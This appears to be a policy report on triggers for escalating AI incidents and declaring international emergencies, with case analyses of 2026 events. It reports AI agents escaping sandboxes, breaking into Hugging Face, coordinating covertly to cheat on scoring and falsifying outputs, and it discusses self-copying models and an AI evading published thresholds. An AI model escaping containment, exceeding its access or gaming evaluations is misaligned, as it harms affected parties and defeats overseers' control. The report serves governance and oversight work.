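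The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no numerical minimum, so one death is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

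China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". That September, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that sorts incidents at generative AI services into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. Of all these rules, this guide comes closest to the graded scales for volcanoes. But Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security, and much less with preventing catastrophes.

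### Eight gates

These rules don't specify when a government should involve other countries. Gomez and colleagues propose a flowchart for that decision, using eight criteria chosen from 27 candidates. An assessor applies the criteria to an incident in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sharing information or offering technical help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

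| Gate | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Was AI a cause? | Discard if clearly not |
| Scope | Do the rules cover this kind of AI system? | Discard if not |
| Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody stolen the weights of a dangerous model? Has the developer lost control? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
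| Clustering | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| Harm and severity | Has any recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| Cross-border spread | Has the harm reached two countries, or does stopping it need action in another country? | Escalate if so; alert in some milder cases |
| Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country affect others? | Escalate if so |
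| Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a fault that other systems could share? | Alert if so; otherwise discard |

In the earlier example, a model has copied itself onto computers in three countries and its developer cannot switch off the copies. This case passes the first two gates and escalates at the third, before anybody is hurt. Under SB 53, the developer would not have to report the loss of control until somebody had died or been injured, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

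Gomez and colleagues dropped intent and novelty, among other criteria. Assessors seldom know early on whether somebody meant to cause harm, and other countries may need to act either way. Leaving out novelty avoids the WHO's problem with the word "extraordinary", which allowed an emergency to end partly because people had grown used to the disease.

#### Causation and scope

At the causation gate, assessors judge whether AI was involved and record how confident they are. An incident marked "yes, low confidence" moves on while others investigate, but one marked "no, low confidence" waits until somebody settles the question. Assessors with almost the same doubts could give either answer, and during a large outage, when nobody knows the cause, a "no" could delay the assessment by days. It would be safer to let every low-confidence incident continue, at least as far as the immediate triggers.

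The scope gate exists because some laws, such as the EU AI Act, exclude military systems. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, so the gate filters nothing out in their version.

#### Immediate triggers

The immediate triggers resemble the short list of diseases that governments must report to the WHO after even a single case. Gomez and colleagues justify them because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm. For example, a developer may know that a thief has copied its weights but not what the thief is doing with them.

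The trigger for loss of control is too broad as written. It applies whenever the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system. That covers every copy of a downloadable model that someone else runs, so assessors would have to escalate many ordinary releases or ignore the rule.

Experts also disagree about what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control and others do not. They warn that the lack of a clear definition could encourage people to cry wolf. They sort scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

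- A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An emergency declaration would be excessive for a deviation and too late for a strict loss of control, so it would matter most for a bounded loss of control. The three might look alike in the first hours. The best available sign of which one is occurring may be whether attempts to stop the system have already failed.

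#### Clustering and severity

The clustering gate covers harms that look minor individually. If chatbots from three companies each encourage a few users to starve themselves, each case might not count as severe on its own, but assessors would add the cases together. They look back 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause (such as a shared model or dataset), 60 days for incidents in a similar setting (such as companion chatbots), and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. Finding most of these links would require a central body with data from several companies.

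Any harm at level 4 ("severe") then escalates, even if it stays within one country. That level includes serious and potentially lasting effects on individuals, so one badly injured hospital patient could qualify. Yet Gomez and colleagues write elsewhere that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can handle it, and Truby makes the same point in his definition of an AI emergency. A better version would consider both severity and whether the country can cope. Someone would need to collect that information in advance, as the WHO does when governments rate themselves each year on 15 capacities for dealing with disease.

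#### Spread, permanence and near misses

The gate for cross-border spread has no minimum level of harm, so an error that costs a few customers money in two countries would escalate. Few faults stay in one country, because people use the same AI services almost everywhere. The milder outcome, an alert, applies when harm is still spreading across borders but is reversible and can be contained without help from abroad.

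The irreversibility gate covers harm that has stopped spreading but that nobody can fully repair. Assessors consider whether people can stop the harm, regain control of the system, restore it technically, and repair the damage to society. For each, they estimate the share of the damage that is permanent, from 0 to 1. For example, if someone poisons a dataset, a company might block the source within hours but have to retrain its model from scratch. If it cannot afford to, the damage counts as permanent.

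Early on, assessors use the worst estimate consistent with the evidence. That would be a bad rule for declaring an emergency, because almost any incident has a frightening worst case. It is more reasonable for escalation, where a mistake does much less harm.

The last gate covers near misses and can lead only to an alert. It applies when the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report near misses separately.

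### Ten incidents put through the gates

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents, and changed details of each to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code in espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made non-consensual sexualised images, some of children, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
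| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert |
| An AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
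| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; nobody has confirmed whether AI helped | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The test is useful for finding unclear rules, but it cannot show how often the framework gives the right answer, because there was no independent list of correct outcomes and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. The two Russian cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten cases involved stolen weights or confirmed help with a weapon, so there is little evidence on how the immediate triggers would work in the most dangerous cases.

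The results also depend heavily on the assessor. Nobody had identified the operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer, or the model behind it, so nobody could have confirmed that its developer was able to shut it down. On a literal reading of the framework, the incident should have escalated. Assessment of the military case stopped at the scope gate, although the final framework doesn't exclude any kind of system. Gomez and colleagues estimated the case's harm at level 5, the highest in the test, and suggest that such cases might go to another body instead of being dropped.

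They also give two conflicting explanations for the Grok result. In one passage, the images reach the severity threshold once assessors add them up. In another, no kind of harm reaches level 4, and the case escalates because it crossed borders. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations by then, so the outcome seems right either way. But if the team that designed the gates is unsure which one the case went through, officials in a hurry will probably disagree about such cases too.

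The ricin case shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether a model's help made a difference, because the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology and the police hold the evidence. Gomez and colleagues take this as support for escalating when a model gives dangerous help, without waiting to learn what the person did with it.

In the Russian influence campaigns, three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the connection. A declaring body that relied only on reports from AI companies would have missed the connection, even if those reports were honest.

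### Four faults, and harms that never end

Comparing their results with existing rules, Gomez and colleagues found four faults that could lead regulators to miss serious incidents:

- Most rules require confirmed harm, so a developer may see a theft or a dangerous conversation and have nothing it must report.
- The rules treat each incident separately and miss patterns made up of many small harms.
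- Some legal terms are impossible to test quickly. An engineer cannot easily tell at midnight whether an incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- The rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, which standing conditions do not.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) suggest working through each kind of incident step by step to see who could know what, and when. Regulators could then set the duty to report at a point that someone can observe. They could also agree in advance on measurable signs that stand in for the legal terms.

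The new framework also has the fourth fault. Once assessors have found that a chatbot used worldwide is harming some people's mental health, the case will meet the gate for cross-border spread every day from then on. Other governments will stop paying attention if the assessors keep escalating it, but assessors who stop escalating may not notice when the harm gets worse.

Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harms the way banks and their regulators treat fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so regulators expect a certain level and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, companies would agree on what to count, measure it continuously, and then decide what change should trigger a report.

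OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. If the agreed tolerance were 0.08%, a report would be due once more than 640,000 of them showed such signs. The number of people affected also needs a limit, because if the user base doubled while the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 560,000 people would show such signs without triggering a report.

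Companies do not yet measure the same thing. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for what it calls disempowerment, which includes distorting a person's view of reality. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 and mild forms in one in 50 to one in 70. OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so nobody can tell from these figures which product does more harm. Moderate and severe cases in Anthropic's data became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. If regulators set the baseline at the end of such a rise, they will treat the higher level as normal.

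### A playbook without triggers

Truby's emergency playbook begins with a common set of triggers and a severity scale, but does not specify the triggers. It also includes a system for countries and companies to exchange essential facts "in minutes, not days", and authenticated messages over analogue channels such as radio. Truby wants every country to have a 24-hour contact point and to register trusted senders and message templates beforehand, so that people can recognise a genuine alert.

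The gates could supply the missing triggers, but only some of them can be assessed as quickly as Truby wants. An official can check the immediate triggers in minutes if the developer cooperates. Gomez and colleagues expect that judging whether a developer can regain control will take days or weeks, and that the damage to society may not be clear for years. A fast first decision would have to rest on the immediate triggers and a rough estimate of severity. Officials would then use the other gates to correct it, as tsunami centres do with sea-level readings.

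In a second op-ed, summarised in NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby warns that a superintelligent AI would probably have anticipated people's responses. If governments published exact triggers, such a system might read them and stay just below the thresholds. Governments could instead publish general triggers and keep some detection methods secret.

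Escalating helps only if the recipient can act. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting laws are written on the assumption that a government can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports. They suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, and asking who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need. In their pilot, the team roughly rated 13 government capabilities and judged that most could not be improvised during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

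The method helps governments decide what to have ready, but as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, it does not provide triggers for using those preparations.

### Acting on what a model can do, or on harm it has done

Triggers for AI emergencies can depend on a model's capabilities or on harm that has already happened. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is a harm trigger. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that uses capability triggers. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can face limits on its development or release.

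The main argument for capability triggers is that they come early. A developer can test a model before release, while it still controls every copy. If regulators wait for deaths, thieves may already have the weights and attackers may already have learned the method. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which reduce the losses. They want Chinese developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for each threshold. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach, requiring developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, so that governments have time to prepare.

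Harm triggers are harder to dispute than capability triggers, because officials can count deaths and damaged computers without seeing a company's tests or agreeing on how dangerous an ability is in theory. Harm triggers also cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, and they do not penalise honest testing. Under a capability trigger, a company that looks hard for dangerous abilities will find more of them than a careless rival.

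An emergency triggered by a capability alone might never end, because once one model crosses a line, its successors and competitors usually follow. Voluntary triggers are also subject to competitive pressure. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

The immediate triggers in the eight-gate framework fall between capability thresholds and harm triggers. They require an event such as a theft or an escape, but not that anybody has been hurt. This seems the best basis for escalation. Capability thresholds suit the developer's own safeguards and confidential notice to governments, because the danger is still in one place. Harm triggers are worth keeping as a backstop for unforeseen events. A capability alone could justify a public declaration if many organisations had to protect themselves before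 others acquired it, for instance if a laboratory's model could break into most hospital networks.

### What a declaration needs that escalation does not

An outcome of "escalate" means that officials should involve other governments, but it does not settle whether they should tell the public. A declaration also needs a practical purpose, some advantage over private coordination, a safe way to describe the danger, and a way to end.

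#### Something for people to do

Under the cost-loss rule, the case for declaring depends on the share of the loss that a declaration would avert. In the earlier example, declaring cost $10 million, the possible loss was $1,000 million and the share was 50%, which gave a threshold of 2%. If a thief copied the weights of a model that can help people make a pathogen, the police could look for the thief and cloud companies could search their computers, but most people could do nothing. If a declaration would avert only 1% of the loss, the threshold would be 10 / (0.01 × 1,000), or 100%, so no evidence could justify declaring.

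WHO committees have disagreed about whether they should take into account that a declaration would help, because the definition of a public health emergency of international concern does not mention it. Rules for AI could avoid this disagreement by requiring the declaring body to name at least one action that the declaration would trigger, and who would take it. For example, hospitals might disconnect certain equipment, or governments might release money and lend specialists.

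Governments can increase the benefit of a declaration by deciding in advance which actions it will trigger. After the poor response to the 2004 tsunami, aid organisations created a system of "clusters", each with a lead agency for a sector such as shelter or health, which start work when an emergency begins. Chatham House notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI without waiting for states to agree a treaty. It also concludes from past crises that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

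#### An advantage over quiet coordination

Private warnings might do nearly as much good as a declaration for less money. Suppose the laboratory with the hospital-hacking model can confidentially warn software suppliers and the largest hospital groups. This costs $1 million and averts 30% of the loss, while a declaration costs $10 million and averts 50%. Declaring adds $9 million to the cost and saves another $200 million if the disaster happens, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is above 9 / 200, or 4.5%. Between about 0.3% and 4.5%, a private warning is the better choice. A body that compared declaring only with doing nothing would use the 2% threshold and declare too often.

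Publicity has the greatest advantage over private warnings when nobody has a list of the people who need to act. Officials can telephone a few cloud companies, but not every clinic running an old program. Publicity also helps governments that would not be told privately, and it gives people an official statement to compare with rumours. Such a statement could be valuable, even if it contains little news, in an emergency that floods social media with false messages, as Truby fears.

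Quiet coordination is better than a public declaration when publicity would warn the wrong person, such as a thief who has not yet passed on stolen model weights. But secrets shared among many governments tend to leak, and a leak can make officials seem to have been hiding the danger. Anyone who coordinates privately should therefore have a public statement ready.

The Option Space describes the argument that a visible case of harm could win support for international rules, and some people would also want publicity for that reason. If a body declared an emergency on those grounds and the danger proved small, people would have good reason to distrust its next declaration.

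#### A warning that does not help attackers

If the declaring body announced that a particular model had given somebody a working method for making a pathogen, others would learn which model to steal or imitate. If hospital equipment is under attack, managers need to know which equipment is at risk, what to do and by when, but not how the attack works. The declaring body can leave out the prompts, the code and the method.

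Protective advice can sometimes help attackers find a flaw. If hospitals are told to disconnect a certain brand of scanner by Friday, attackers learn where to look and have until Friday to use the flaw. Security researchers handle the same problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing once a fix exists. A declaring body could do the same if the danger allows a few days' delay, and publish at once if attackers are already using the flaw.

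Withholding details makes a declaration harder to check, and a government that dislikes the declaration can claim the evidence is weak. The body could show the full evidence to technical experts from several countries, including some that do not trust one another, and publish whether they agree. It could also publish its probability estimate, which would not help an attacker.

#### An ending when nobody can recall the ability

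A disease emergency can end when the outbreak does. But nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded or make a known method of attack secret again, so an emergency declared over either would never end if it had to last until the danger had gone.

Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from the clean-up of polluted land. Regulators sometimes restore a site completely, but may accept some remaining pollution if the land will become a car park rather than a playground. For AI, the declaring body could name a "target state" when it declares the emergency. In the hospital case, this might be that 95% of hospitals have installed the fix and no new break-ins have occurred for 30 days. For a model that has copied itself, it might be that several complete searches by cloud companies have found no running copies, although these searches would not cover computers outside the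 companies' control.

When the target is met, the body can end the emergency and say publicly what danger remains. Long-term guidance, like the WHO's standing recommendations for COVID-19, could then address that danger. If the target turns out to be unreachable, the declaration should still expire on a fixed date unless the body publishes a reason to renew it. Otherwise every widely copied model with a dangerous ability could lead to a permanent emergency.

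## Applying the criteria to AI events of 2026

This section tests four events from the second half of 2026 against the eight gates that Gomez and colleagues proposed. They tried the gates only on earlier incidents, so the verdicts below are this report's own analysis. Each verdict is one of their three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard.

| Event | First verdict | Later verdict | Deciding gate | What a declaring body would have lacked |
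|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Alert, 16 July | Escalate, 21 July; alert again from 28 July | Immediate triggers (loss of control) | Logs showing whose agents they were |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks increase | None before September | Escalate, October | Clustering | The normal rate of attacks, and the share that use AI |
| AI finds weaknesses in cryptography | Alert, when the US government learned of them | Still alert, 5 December | Near miss | Which algorithms are weak, and how hard an attack would be |
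| Large technology outages | Escalate, 13 November, if suspicion is enough | Discard, 18 November | Causation | Why each system failed, and how many failures are normal |

None of the four justified an international emergency declaration, though the reasons differ.

### Hugging Face: did OpenAI lose control?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and was running them on isolated computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

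The evaluation group METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat.

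| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents crash an internal service | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, at some point before 16 July |
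| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in | The public, but not whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the break-in | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous agent was responsible and that the model behind it was unknown. A declaring body would have known only this on 16 July. The most likely explanation was a criminal using somebody's AI tools, and Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion, which points to an alert. An assessor who applied the criteria literally could have escalated, but Gomez and colleagues settled for an alert when an unidentified agent attacked a software maintainer.

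Once OpenAI identified its own agents, the question became whether it had lost control of them. It arguably had from 8 to 19 July, when agents worked outside their restrictions for 11 days without the security team noticing. One can argue the opposite because the models ran on OpenAI's systems and its staff began stopping the test runs on the day the alert came. However, being able to stop the agents did not amount to control while the security team was unaware of what they were doing.

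The wording of the trigger also favours escalation, because it requires a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and OpenAI could not have confirmed that on 21 July. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It also said it had deactivated the main model, so escalation could reasonably have ended then. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the incident was a "deviation", the mildest kind.

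An alert should have stayed in place, because other developers' models may behave the same way. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. An emergency declaration would have added little, because by the time anyone outside OpenAI could have made one, the runs were stopping and few others had any action to take.

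Assessors could still disagree over whether an incident that begins in a test counts. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report a loss of control only if it happens outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers it. A better reading is that testing is no longer structured once the model gets outside the test environment.

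It is similarly unclear whether California's SB 53 would require a report. Nobody was hurt, so the clearest remaining ground would be the law's clause on models that deceive their developer. Greenblatt reports deliberately falsified outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts studied. But the falsifications were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Hugging Face could see the damage but not its source. OpenAI had logs of the source but had not connected them to the damage. A body with the power to ask every leading developer on 16 July to search its logs might have found the agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. That would have depended on OpenAI searching well, and what one team saw in late May had not reached the leaders who handled the July incident.

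The body would also have had trouble checking OpenAI's account afterwards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach from the investigation. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of whether it had regained control, and on its statement that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings.

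### Cyberattacks: a rise with no first day

Officials and companies had predicted the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks for months, but no single incident marks its start. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a letter with a similar warning, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The gates would not have applied to either warning, because they assess incidents and these were forecasts.

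Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

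Most of these attacks would be too small to escalate individually. But the clustering gate's 90-day window groups those from September to late November, and together they clearly cross borders. The gates would therefore have returned "escalate" by mid-October and, as they would for any ongoing condition, every day since.

The tolerance that Gomez and colleagues suggest for standing conditions works better here. If Japan had set its tolerance at 400 reports a month, twice the spring level, October's reports would have passed it on about 8 October, since they arrived at about 52 a day. That is nearly seven weeks before the NCSC's public report. The regulator would then have escalated once and set a new level for the next escalation. This is hindsight, and the NCSC may have warned other governments privately long before it said anything in public.

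The Japanese figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and one break-in at a company that stores data for others can produce a report from each of its customers. A declaring body would need to know how many separate attacks there were and how many used AI, and no regulator has published those numbers.

Assessors could also dispute the cause, arguing that the real one is bad security. The NCSC said the attacks were not new in kind, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and in NCSC's *Cyber chief* it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. But the causation gate requires only that AI be *a* cause, and attackers who can try more systems in a night will find more that are poorly secured.

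A declaration would have suited this problem poorly. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so a declaration would mostly have repeated existing advice, and it would have had no clear end point. Something like the WHO's standing recommendations would work better.

Another escalation may now be due. In November the NCSC expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both statements could be true if the FBI meant attempted attacks and the NCSC meant successful ones. Gomez and colleagues recommend reacting to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. A shift towards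 power or water systems would qualify even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### Cryptography: a secret that governments half announced

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there.

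Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal agencies had publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that in its guidance the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them.

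These messages are consistent, since replacing encryption takes years and has to start long before the danger is close. Many people still found them alarming. Anthropic had published research on the new post-quantum methods on 30 November, and it was unclear which discovery the agencies meant. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agencies meant a different discovery, which was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of it through classified channels.

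The case qualifies for an alert under the near-miss gate, because severe harm was possible and every country uses the same algorithms. It does not meet the earlier gates, because no model helped with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, no weights were missing, and nobody has reported any harm.

There are two good arguments for escalating instead. First, stopping the harm requires action in every country, and some assessors would count this under cross-border spread even before any harm occurs. Second, the damage could be permanent. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital's records have already been stolen, changing its encryption will not protect them.

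A declaring body would have had to decide whether to declare an emergency without knowing which algorithms were weak, how much computing an attack would need, or whether anybody else had found the same thing. But if two laboratories made such discoveries independently within months of each other, a third with comparable models could probably do so too. Private warnings give defenders time to act only until that happens.

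Quiet coordination seems to have been right at first. Attackers could have used the details, and there is no public sign that anybody did. But private warnings could not reach everyone who must replace old encryption, because nobody has a list of them. Governments eventually had to go public, but their announcement was alarming and too vague for most people to act on.

Rumours spread in the absence of public details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research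 presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

An emergency declaration on 2 December would probably have made this worse. It could not have named the algorithms safely either, and most people did not need to do anything. Whitehouse said devices that update automatically would get the new protection. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

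A clearer announcement would have helped more. In a statement on 5 December, the companies explained that the weaknesses were unrelated to the research of 30 November and did not affect the new standards. The government could have published that explanation on the first day.

It could also have brought in independent reviewers. Anthropic had shown its November research to an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing it, and Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers then judged it no threat to cryptography in use. The same panel could have read the secret findings and published a one-line opinion. Instead, the public had to rely on the governments keeping the discovery secret and on the companies that made it, which were also arguing in the same statement against slowing their research.

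Deadlines may be better evidence of the danger than any of the statements. Britain kept its 2030 target for the most important systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This could be because the people who know most are the most worried, because AI companies are attractive targets that can move quickly, or both.

### The November outages: a week of suspicious failures

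McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, lists seven large failures in six days:

- On Thursday 12 November, more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users could not send or receive email. (The Associated Press dates this to 11 November.)
- On Friday 13 November, flights stopped across the United States, and the human-resources company Workday went down.
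- On Monday 16 November, problems hit Chase's banking services and the tools United Airlines uses to communicate with its pilots.
- On Tuesday 17 November, the NSA's internal network crashed and Apple had an outage.

Many people online suspected that cyberattacks or AI had caused the outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that by 18 November the US government had said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by an attack. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade.

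A body that acts on suspicion would probably have raised a false alarm here. On 13 November its assessors would have had almost no evidence at the causation gate, so a low-confidence "yes" or "no" would have been reasonable. A "yes" would have led to "escalate" because Microsoft's outage was worldwide. If they had answered "no", the assessors would have waited for investigators to find the causes and then discarded the case.

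The body would also have needed to know how unusual such a week was. If large failures happen independently and at a steady rate, a week with seven or more would occur by chance about once in four years if the average were two a week, and about once in nine weeks if it were four. There seems to be no agreed count of these failures, and the rate may be rising, because companies are hurrying to fix flaws that AI tools have found and the fixes sometimes cause failures.

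According to the Associated Press, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of hurried patching. An assessor applying the gate literally could therefore say that AI was a cause after all, although other countries could have done nothing useful with that verdict.

The cost-loss rule would not have prevented a false alarm either. Suppose the body had put the chance of a coordinated AI attack at 3% on 16 November. With the costs used earlier, that is above the 2% threshold, so a body that had to choose that day should have declared. But the companies and the government had an answer within two days. Under the formula for delay, it was better to wait those two days unless waiting would have cut the share of the loss that a declaration could avert from 50% to below about 18%. The body could have telephoned the companies in that time, which costs next to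 nothing.

On Santorini in 2025, officials found precautions that made sense whether magma or ordinary fault movement was causing the earthquakes. The choice was harder during the November outages, because pausing software updates would have helped if bad updates were the cause, but would have left known flaws open to attackers if they were the cause.

By 25 November the Associated Press had added a real attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system, to its list. A body that had mistakenly declared an emergency on 16 November would still have been explaining the error at that point.
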